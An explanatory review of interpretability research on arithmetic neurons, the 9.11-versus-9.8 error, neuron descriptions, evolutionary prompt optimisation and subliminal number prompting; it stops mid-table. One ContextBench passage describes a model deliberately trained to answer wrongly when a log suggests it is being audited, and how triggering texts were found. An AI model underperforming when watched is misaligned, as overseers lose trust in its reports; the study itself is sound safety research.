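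Each neuron's average activation, plotted against the sum, rises and falls with one of the six periods, and the neuron's value vector writes to the angle with that same period. Grouping the 28 neurons by period gives six clusters without the co-occurrence statistics described earlier. The neurons with a period of 100 matter only for plain addition, since the other tasks never produce sums that large.

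### Switching the addition neurons off

The table gives the model's accuracy after different edits to layer 18. The three tasks about time use only offsets within one cycle, such as 1 to 12 months.

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons at zero | Only the 28 active | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
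| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than silencing them, as expected if they encode angles. Silencing removes information, while reversing an angle moves it to the opposite side of the circle and gives later layers a wrong value. Switching off only the two neurons with a period of 2 had a narrower effect, moving probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. This would happen if the model still represented the rough size of the sum but not whether it was odd or even.

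Keeping only the 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by about 8 points, mostly on sums of two large numbers. The cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Keeping only these neurons also works less well when the wording changes. On questions about the time of a flight, the intact model was right 39.5% of the time. It scored 23.0% without the 28 neurons and 20.3% with only them, so the other neurons in the layer mattered at least as much there.

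The researchers could also steer the model by setting the angles to those of another number. On average, this moved the answers to the chosen target in all four tasks, including the three about time, even though they had learned the angles only from plain sums. They had to make the edit ten times as strong as the original signal, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "Three months after January". These results come from one model and only from adding forwards in time. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

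### A bag of rough rules

Two years earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) described arithmetic as a less orderly process. The study covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers looked for the parts that matter using activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes to match the first run. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic ability.

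Each of these neurons seems to apply a rough rule, or heuristic. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. A few such rules together can identify the answer, though no single one does. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, 16 are even. Only three of these, 158, 168 and 178, leave a remainder of 3 after division by 5, and one more range rule would leave only 158.

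An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of rule. To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on calculations the rule applies to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell less on other calculations. The partial drop is consistent with several rules supporting each answer. Calculations that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules.

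The two accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron from the period-5 cluster is active for sums with a certain remainder after division by 5, which is one of Nikankin's rules. In both studies, no single neuron computes the sum. The accounts differ on how the neurons combine. In Nikankin's, the neurons are independent rules that each add a little to the score of the right number. In Feucht's, the neurons within a cluster write vectors that add up to an angle, and that angle is correct for the whole sum even if no single neuron's contribution is.

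Angles do not explain everything, though. A neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180 fits none of the six periods, since a period of 100 would make it active again between 50 and 80. Nikankin and colleagues therefore regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism. Their study covers four operations and half the model's layers, while Feucht's focuses on addition and the layer where the sum first appears. Range neurons in later layers may help turn the computed sum into a token. Researchers still disagree over whether to call any of this an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation, and this view has some support, since an intact model gets 5% of sums up to 100 + 100 wrong.

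### Arithmetic groups from ordinary text

Both studies began with arithmetic questions. Shilov and colleagues, whose search started from ordinary text, came across numerical groups anyway:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | Intact model | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 8 | 18–19 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three, 88% | four, 65% |
| Multiplication | 42 | 18–21 | "799 = 17 x" | 47, 100% | 43, 51% |
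| Ordinal endings | 21 | 9 layers from 1 to 27 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd, 100% | th, 99% |

The addition group spans some of the same layers as Feucht's neurons, including layer 18, and its example shows the mechanism operating in a sentence with no plus sign. The multiplication group also helps with division and with converting kilometres to miles. The wrong answers, "Four" and 43, are close to the right numbers, so the rest of the model still seems to represent their approximate size. The third group probably does no calculation, because choosing "nd" after 22 only requires recognising how the number ends.

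### Bible verses and 9.11

GPT-2 Small has neurons for comparing numbers, which is a different task from adding them. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17". The model has to choose a later year, and the researchers traced that choice to specific MLP neurons.

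In October 2024, the AI research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool for examining the neurons behind an answer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one demonstration, Llama answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, a mistake many chatbots made at the time. The active neurons included some for Bible verses and others for topics unrelated to arithmetic.

Monitor can show this because every neuron in the model has a written description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write these descriptions from texts that activate each neuron. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures of quality. A user can search the descriptions for a topic and switch off all the matching neurons. When Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons, Llama's accuracy at comparing numbers rose by 21 percentage points.

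Such neurons could plausibly mislead the model because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in the Bible, so a model that treats the numbers as verse references would put 9.11 after 9.8. Dates and software versions follow the same order. But Transluce presented the result as a technical demonstration without detailed controls, and accuracy could have risen for other reasons. Removing an equal number of equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions might have helped as much. The edit might also have made the model more likely to choose the decimal with fewer digits in general, which would correct its comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 but make it get 9.1 and 9.11 wrong. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

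The neuron descriptions are also uncertain. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues units inside language models, lists two automatic labels for an SAE feature in the same Llama model. One is "religious texts", and the other specifies references and markers such as "1:16" and "Verse". A unit that responds to two numbers separated by punctuation could be given either label, because that pattern is common in Bible references. If the neurons Transluce switched off were of this kind, they may have been responding more to the format of "9.11" than to any connection with scripture.

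### Prompt formats and tokens

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) offers a different explanation for the same mistake in the same model. Llama always chose 9.11 when the question was in a "Q:" and "A:" format, but always chose 9.8 when it was in a plain prompt ending in "Answer:". Copying layer 10's attention output from the plain run into the Q&A run corrected the answer, and copying it the other way introduced the mistake. Copying from the plain run at layer 9 or 11 did not correct the answer. On this account, the format changes what attention passes on, well before the answer appears.

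The reported 1,000 runs per format are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable token, so repeating a prompt adds almost nothing. He also reports that any eight of layer 10's even-numbered attention heads can repair the mistake and that odd-numbered heads never can. That would be surprising, since the numbers are arbitrary labels and a developer could reorder the heads without changing the model's output. He looks for the layer where the two runs diverge by tracking the probability of the token "9", but both "9.8" and "9.11" start with that token.

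A small test on other pairs is more useful:

| Pair | Plain format | Q&A format | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |

So the repair worked on one of the two pairs that needed it. The table is also evidence against tokenisation, the most common explanation for the mistake. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) both attribute the mistake to how software splits numbers. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", and comparing the last pieces makes 9.11 seem larger than 9.8 because 11 is more than 8. The same reasoning predicts a mistake on all five pairs, since 12 is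 more than 7, 85 more than 9, and 25 more than 4, but Llama made it on only two. The number's tokens are also the same in both formats, so tokenisation can't explain why the answer changes, although it may make the mistake possible. The Bible-verse explanation has a similar problem, because 8:7 and 8:12 look just as much like verses as 9:8 and 9:11.

Comparing models would better test whether tokenisation is the main reason they rank 9.11 above 9.8. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Llama 3 represents 10 and 100 as single tokens, while Gemma and Qwen split them into digits. If tokenisation is the main cause, models that split numbers into digits should make this mistake less often, because the first token after the decimal point is 1 in 9.11 and 8 in 9.8.

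Both papers that blame tokenisation still cite the mistake in 2026, but there appears to be no published test of it on that year's leading models. Newer models do make other errors that depend on tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined misalignment errors, in which a model adding long numbers lines up the wrong digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, so they divided evenly into three-digit tokens. Splitting numbers into single digits doesn't seem to solve the problem, because models that do so made more misalignment errors overall.

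Irrelevant numbers can also make a model perform worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, found that adding them to mathematics problems cut performance by up to 65% in some models. The experiment measured only the answers, so we cannot tell whether the extra numbers affected the neurons that do the arithmetic or activated unrelated ones.

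## Finding the inputs that activate a chosen neuron or feature

Most labels for neurons and features are based on texts that activate them. When Transluce switched off Llama's Bible-verse neurons, for example, it relied on descriptions that another model had written from texts that activated each neuron. Researchers can find such texts by running a model over a large text collection and keeping the passages with the strongest activations. They can also use an algorithm to generate text that activates a chosen neuron or feature as strongly as possible.

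### Neurons that respond to single tokens

The easiest neurons to match with inputs are those that respond to a single word. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) looked for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU function, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero. The study recorded which tokens activated each neuron across more than 5 million tokens of text.

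They called a neuron a token detector if, for some set of at most five tokens, it was active at least 95% of the times each token appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. Suppose "weather" appears 1,000 times and a neuron is active on 970 of them. If the neuron is also active on 20 occurrences of other tokens, "weather" accounts for 98% of its activations, and it passes. If it is active on 400 occurrences of other tokens, the share falls to 71%, and it fails. The neuron's 25 strongest examples could be the same in both cases, so a list of them might not distinguish the two.

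The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Over 80% of the detectors also make the model less likely to predict the word they detect. One neuron that responds to "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather", presumably because a word rarely follows itself. As with the two neurons that suppress "fraction", this effect on predictions can't be seen from the activating texts alone.

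Voita and colleagues found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens. They also found neurons whose activity depends on position in the text and hardly at all on wording, such as neurons that are active only near the start. An annotator who read the top examples for such a neuron might find a pattern in the words that is unrelated to why the neuron was active.

The 95% test is harder to apply to newer models. Gated neurons are rarely exactly zero, so researchers would have to choose a cut-off for counting one as active, and the number of detectors they found would depend on that cut-off.

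### Neurons with several meanings

A single description suits a token detector but not a polysemantic neuron. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, try to list each of a neuron's meanings separately:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the texts that activate the neuron most and writes broad descriptions.
2. It splits these into single conditions, such as "activates on the '#' symbol in comments".
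3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording and picks one to represent each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative up to five times and keeps the version with the best score.

Another model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The researchers applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. Because the descriptions already separated the meanings before rewriting, this comparison doesn't show how much the separation itself helps.

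The number of meanings also depends on how the descriptions are worded, and the method can count one meaning several times or lose another. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, it lists the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and the names of any towns in the world. The last description includes the other two. For another neuron, the first drafts mention words such as "calculate" and "compute", but the final list drops them. Its six descriptions are all about programming code, and three of them concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment.

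### How the strongest examples mislead

NeuronScope still starts from a neuron's strongest activations, which may not represent its usual activity. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open research model. Above an activation of 5, this neuron responds almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Below 5, many unrelated texts activate it. Someone who read only the top examples would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to such phrases.

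The same thing happens in image models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature that seems to represent a tennis ball at its highest activations. At lower activations, the images mostly show green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball.

Top examples also can't show where a unit fails to activate. Even if every top example for a feature mentions watermelons, the feature may be inactive on many other sentences about them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. Among 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

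Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why some test sentences failed to activate a feature. Human judges who did not know where each text came from called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Most of the interpretable features were reliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features they sampled because they were rare or often inactive on shortened excerpts, so the figures may not apply to those features.

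The highlighted token may also not be what the feature represents. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a feature linked to conscientiousness is active mainly on full stops. By the full stop, the model has read the whole sentence, so the feature may summarise what came before. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that personality features are often most active at the ends of sentences. In the same paper, a conscientiousness feature still distinguished contrasting behaviours after the researchers paraphrased the texts, which a feature for punctuation alone would be unlikely to do.

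The choice of activating examples can also change which features get the best descriptions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, generated and scored descriptions for about 250 SAE features at a time. When they drew a new random set of examples from the same text collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less, on three of the four scoring methods. The average score across features changed much less, so the instability is easy to overlook. Each collection had only 320,000 tokens, and a larger one might give steadier results.

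### Writing text to activate a unit

A search can find only the texts in its collection. Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, or EPO, to write new ones. It looks for the text t that maximises

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here f(t) is the chosen unit's activation, n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability a language model assigns to the i-th token given the earlier ones. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each unlikely token lowers the score. The original paper writes the second term as minus the average cross-entropy, which is equivalent because each token's cross-entropy is −log pᵢ.

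The sign on the log-probabilities is easy to get wrong. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) prints a plus sign between −f(t) and the log-probabilities. Minimising that expression would reward improbable text, while maximising it would reward fluent text that barely activates the unit.

The constant λ sets how much activation the search trades for more natural text. The table shows the scores of two texts that EPO generated for the "example" neuron.

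| Text | Activation | Average cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The nonsensical text scores higher than the readable one only when λ is below about 0.66. Ordinary 12-token excerpts have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a typical probability of 1 in 40 per token, compared with about 1 in 2,200 for the nonsensical text. Because the best trade-off varies from unit to unit, EPO searches with eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10 at once and returns a range of texts.

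### Why searching over tokens is hard

An algorithm that designs an image to activate a neuron can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the activation rises. Tokens don't allow such small changes, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat". Trying every combination is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens.

EPO uses gradients to narrow the choice. Replacing a token is too large a change for a gradient to predict accurately, so EPO uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements and then checks them by running the model:

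1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens.
3. Make 32 copies of each text and replace one token in each copy with one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text and continue from that one.

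The search often gets stuck because it changes one token at a time. If a better text needs a two-token word, replacing only one token produces a non-word that scores badly, so the search rejects that change and never makes the second. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different starting points, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A low result from one run is therefore weak evidence that no strong input exists.

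The successful runs showed more of what the neuron responds to, including the Spanish word "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations like "ie for example". At an ordinary level of fluency, the best EPO texts raised the activation 1 to 1.5 units above the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. But when Thompson and colleagues tried to activate random directions in the residual stream with reasonably fluent text, searching 100 million tokens of existing text worked slightly better than EPO. EPO's advantage is clearest for unusual text. It takes a few minutes for each neuron or direction, whereas one pass through a text collection can find examples for thousands of them.

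EPO has the same problem as top examples, because it searches for text that activates a unit even more strongly. Thompson and colleagues themselves warn that the texts it finds may not represent a unit's normal role.

### ContextBench and its 205 features

Graham and colleagues tested EPO on SAE features, which they expected to be more precise targets than neurons. They selected 205 from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from features for a single token to features for a whole language or topic. They also developed two variants of EPO that can change several tokens at once:

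- EPO-Assist shows the current texts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds its suggestions to the search.
- EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of the others. Every 15 rounds, it has LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, rewrite the rest.

The detailed scores cover the 102 Gemma features. An activation of 1 is supposed to equal that of the strongest known example from the training text. The results include only texts with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

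| Method | Average of highest activations | Features on which EPO-Inpainting did better |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 56% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 60% |
| GCG (similar to EPO, without the fluency term) | 2.11 | 92% |
| Examples from training text | 0.85 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, given examples and a description | 0.45 | 99% |

All the EPO methods clearly outperform GPT-4o and the existing examples, but the differences among them are much less certain. For instance, EPO-Inpainting won 56% of its comparisons with EPO-Assist, with a 95% interval from 46% to 66%. The average activations are less reliable than the win rates. One example from the training text scored 35.38, although none should exceed 1, so the scaling must have failed for at least one feature.

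The advantage also depends on whether the goal is to maximise a feature's peak activation or its average activation over the whole text. When maximising the average, EPO-Inpainting beat the training examples on only half of the features, and GCG beat every other method on most.

The fluency limit allows a cross-entropy of up to 9, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token. Thompson and colleagues treated only texts below 6 as similar to ordinary writing, so many of the winning texts may not read naturally, although the two studies used texts of different lengths and their numbers aren't exactly comparable.

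Even so, the new texts corrected some misleading labels. Neuronpedia's description of one feature misled GPT-4o, but the EPO texts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Another feature, which seemed to represent recent celebrities, responded more strongly to famous people from the past.

### How "shingles" made "rash" more likely

The same search can target the model's next word instead of an internal feature. Graham and colleagues wrote short stories in which one sentence could be changed to make a chosen word more likely at the end. In one, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The sentence to be changed originally says he had worked with policy researchers, which favours "sound". The goal was to rewrite it to favour "rash", in the sense of hasty.

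EPO replaced the sentence with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles is an illness that causes a skin rash, so the search had raised the score of "rash" through its medical meaning. Both meanings of "rash" share the same token, and the formula rewards that token whatever it means.

The researchers checked 20 stories for such shortcuts. EPO used a second meaning in one and inserted the target word itself in eight, while EPO-Assist inserted it in two. A filter can reject texts that contain the target word, but second meanings are harder to rule out in advance. A feature can have a similar problem if it responds to a spelling that two ideas share.

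### Whether behaviour follows activation

The 205-feature task measures activation and fluency, so it doesn't show whether activating a feature changes what the model does. Another ContextBench experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers had trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to answer science questions wrongly when a system log in the prompt suggested that someone was auditing the model. They first used EPO to raise the scores of wrong answers, but none of the texts it produced resembled an audit log.

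They then trained a linear probe, which learns a direction in activation space that separates prompts with the audit log from prompts without it. Texts that EPO generated to maximise activation along this direction made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, the researchers needed examples of the trigger to find the direction, and they had deliberately trained the model to react to that trigger. An ordinary preference may not depend so closely on a single direction.

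Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which apply a similar idea to character traits. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses these vectors to predict a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts.

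To build the vector for empathy, they write five pairs of system prompts, one asking for warmth and the other for detachment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers 40 questions under each prompt, giving 400 replies. Another model rates the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard replies that don't match their prompt. The persona vector is

v = average activations for empathetic replies − average activations for detached replies

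To predict how empathetic a new chatbot will be, they project the activations at the last token of its system prompt onto v, which measures how far the activations point in v's direction. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activations are (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A prompt with activations of (−1, 1) would get 0.2, so the first chatbot should be more empathetic.

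In an online study, Karny and colleagues compared users' expectations of 15 traits with these activations and found that users misjudged 11 of them. They used the activations as the right answer, so the comparison can't show that the activations predict what the chatbot will write. A direct test has to compare the projection with independent ratings of the replies.

Even a high correlation in such a test could be misleading. Suppose the model is told to be kind in ten prompts, which have projections near 5, and cruel in ten others, which have projections near −5. The projection will correlate almost perfectly with kindness in the replies, even if it can't predict which of the kind prompts produces the kindest replies. Anyone could predict as much by reading the prompts. A harder test would use prompts that don't mention the trait, as when a number shifts an unrelated preference.

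Overlapping traits are another difficulty. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) started with nine candidate traits and kept three roughly independent ones: sycophantic, evil and dishonest. If two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8, moving the activations by 5 along one raises the projection onto the other by 4. A high reading for "evil" could then come from a prompt about dishonesty.

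Where the measurement is taken also matters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen 3 32B using an "assistant axis", a direction for how close the model is to its usual helpful persona. The researchers ran one conversation in which the model drifts into another persona, then repeated it while limiting that drift only during the model's replies. The axis readings on the user's messages stayed largely the same, even though the model's persona in its replies differed. The researchers suggest that the axis describes the user while the model is reading and the model itself while it is writing. If so, a reading from a user's message may not predict the reply. One conversation is very little evidence, but it is a reason to measure at several positions.

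### Why an input is blunter than an edit

Editing activations directly starts with the ones the researcher has chosen, whereas changing the text alters many at once. EPO doesn't limit these side effects, because it rewards high activation in one unit without penalising activity in others. The sentence about shingles probably activated units for illness, pain and garbled text along with whatever raised the score of "rash".

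If a text activates a feature and the model's behaviour changes, the feature may not be the cause. To check, researchers can run the same text again while holding the feature at the value it had on the original text. If the new behaviour disappears, the change probably depended on that feature. If it remains, some other effect of the text was enough to cause it. Researchers can also compare several texts that activate the feature equally but have little else in common. A behaviour that appears with only one of them probably comes from something else in that text.

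Inputs do have one advantage over edits: they can't put the model in a state that no text would produce.

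## How a number in the prompt can shift an unrelated answer

A short, ordinary input can change an answer that seems unrelated to it. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal prompting in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. When they told Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that it loved the number 23 and then asked for its favourite animal, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

The researchers were trying to explain how training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference. They propose that this effect and the effect of a number in the prompt both occur because certain numbers and certain animals have overlapping vectors in the model's output vocabulary. Later studies also find that a number in the prompt can shift the model's scores for animals, but they give much less support to this explanation.

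### From owls to 087 and back

The experiment runs in both directions:

1. The researchers tell the model that it loves owls and ask for its favourite animal. "Owl" is the most likely answer, but every other token gets some probability too. They look through the numbers and pick the one with the highest probability, such as 087.
2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that it loves 087, ask the same question, and check whether "owl" has become more likely.

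Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, gives the full wording of a later version. The instruction begins "You love 087. You think about 087 all the time" and continues similarly for two more sentences. The model's reply already starts with "My favorite animal is the", so the next token should be an animal.

Zur and colleagues count 12 of 18 animals as successes. Putting 087 in the prompt moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely tokens. Zur and colleagues don't give its new probability, and a token at 1% may already have been close to the top five, so this effect could be far smaller than the one for cats. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) lists a second well-known pair, 747 and eagles, among the original pairs.

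It is unclear which model produced the pair of 087 and owls. Zur and colleagues say their results are for Qwen2.5, which would split 087 into three single-digit tokens. Newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits, including 087, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The LessWrong post *Was it owl a dream* (2026) notes that the code from Zur and colleagues uses Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters interchangeably, so the pair may come from one of those Llama models.

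### Why output vectors overlap

The proposed explanation is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of an apparently unrelated token, and vice versa. This is thought to happen because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the output vectors have dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens, each with an output vector of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 such vectors can all be at right angles to one another, so many must overlap. Zur and colleagues call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

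In an invented example, the output vectors for "owl" and "087" both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.10. A cosine of 1 would mean that they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. A prompt about owls adds 10 units to the final hidden state in the direction of "owl". The scores then change by

- "owl": 10 × 1 = 10
- "087": 10 × 0.10 = 1
- a number whose vector is at right angles to "owl": 10 × 0 = 0

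Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so the odds of 087 relative to the unaligned number rise by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7.

The probability of 087 can still fall, because "owl" gains far more. Suppose "owl" starts at 1%, 087 starts at 0.001%, and all other scores stay the same. "Owl" then rises to 99.5%, and 087 drops to about 0.00001%, though it loses proportionally less than other numbers do. This kind of overlap would matter mainly when the model chooses between numbers, such as when writing a list of them.

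The same arithmetic works in reverse. If a prompt about 087 pushes the final state 10 units towards "087", the score of "owl" rises by 1, which multiplies its odds against an unaligned animal by the same factor of 2.7. If "owl" started with a probability of 1%, it would end up at about 2.7%, provided "087" itself remains an unlikely answer.

### How much the overlap can explain

When there are more vectors than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, but it can be small. For 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine (the root mean square over all pairs) can't be lower than about 0.015, and vectors in random directions come very close to that minimum. At that cosine, the push of 10 units would raise the odds of 087 by only 16%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* made a similar point. Any stronger overlap would have to come from how training arranged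 the vectors, and the post didn't measure the cosine between "owl" and "087".

The largest reported effect is also hard to explain by overlap alone. A rise from 1% to 90% means that the score of "cat" went up by about 6.8 relative to everything else. If that came from a push towards "23" and a cosine of 0.10, the score of "23" would have gone up by 68, and the model would have answered "23" when asked for its favourite animal. Either the two vectors overlap far more than in the example, or the layers before the output raise the score of "cat" in some other way.

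The reverse argument also depends on a step that the prompting experiment doesn't show. The number appears in the instructions, many tokens before the answer, so attention would have to carry it to the position where the model predicts the animal. It would then have to make the model more likely to say the number at that position.

*Was it owl a dream* looks for signs of entanglement from animals to numbers inside Llama 3.2 1B. Its author used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the output vectors, to see which tokens the model was moving towards. When the prompt included an instruction to love an animal, the gap between that animal's score and its score without the instruction grew steadily through the layers, with an average slope of 0.18. For the 50 numbers most entangled with ten animals, the slope was only 0.03, which the author describes as basically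 flat.

This result is weaker evidence against entanglement than it seems, because it fits a weak overlap as well as no overlap. With a cosine of 0.10 and vectors of equal length, the number should gain a tenth as much as the animal, a slope of about 0.02.

The post's second observation, which is more damaging, comes from data that Zur and colleagues published on how much each instruction changed each number's score. Most of the variation was between animals. The instruction to love peacocks raised every number's score by around 9, while the one to love octopuses didn't raise any. A change shared by all numbers doesn't affect their odds relative to one another, so the "entangled" number for each animal may simply be the one that happened to come out slightly ahead. The author spent one night on the project, assumed that the 1B and 8B models have the same pairs, and calls the results inconclusive.

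### Similar vectors, different behaviour

Velmurugan made the measurement missing from the original post, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The study covers 18 animals and the 1,110 tokens of one to three digits in Llama's vocabulary. For each animal, it compares two lists with one entry per number. The first gives the cosine between the output vectors of the animal and the number, and the second gives the log-probability of the animal when the prompt declares a love for that number.

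If overlap explained everything, and each number received an equally strong push, the two lists would correlate almost perfectly. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model. Correlations of that size account for about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation. The correlation was lower in the 70B model for 14 of the 18 animals.

Part of the correlation isn't specific to the animal. When Velmurugan compared an animal's scores with the output vectors of the other 17 animals, the correlation was still about 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the 70B model. The 70B figure is more than half the correlation with the animal's own vector.

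The drop from 8B to 70B is not clear evidence against entanglement. The larger model has 8,192 dimensions for the same vocabulary, so its vectors have more room, and the lowest possible typical cosine is 0.011 instead of 0.015. If crowding ties numbers to animals, the tie should be weaker in a larger model. But then the animals' influence on numbers and the numbers' influence on animals should both weaken too. Velmurugan checked how well the two directions agree by correlating each number's score after a prompt about the animal with the animal's score after a prompt about the number. The correlation was 0.109 at 8B and 0.085 at 70B, a difference small enough to be chance.

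These are averages over more than a thousand numbers, so a few strong pairs could still exist. Zur and colleagues picked the number that scored highest for each animal, which is where one would expect to find such pairs. But the averages do rule out the overlap of output vectors as the main reason different numbers favour different animals in these two models.

### Copying the answer state

Velmurugan also used activation patching to find the layer at which the number's effect reaches the last token, where the model gives its answer. The experiment uses two prompts that differ only in the number, say 412 and 087. Partway through the run on the second prompt (the recipient), the researcher replaces the residual stream at the last token with the one from the same layer of the run on the first prompt (the donor). The researcher changes nothing else, so the recipient's instructions still contain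 087, and then lets the model finish its computation.

The outcome is the animal's score minus the average score of the other animals. For each animal and layer, Velmurugan fitted the equation

score after the swap = constant + β × donor's normal score + γ × recipient's normal score

A β of 1 and a γ of 0 would mean that the answer follows the copied state completely, while a β of 0 and a γ of 1 would mean that the swap has no effect. The study used 256 three-digit numbers in 128 pairs and ran each pair in both directions.

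| Depth of the swap | 8B: donor (β) | 8B: recipient (γ) | 70B: donor (β) | 70B: recipient (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
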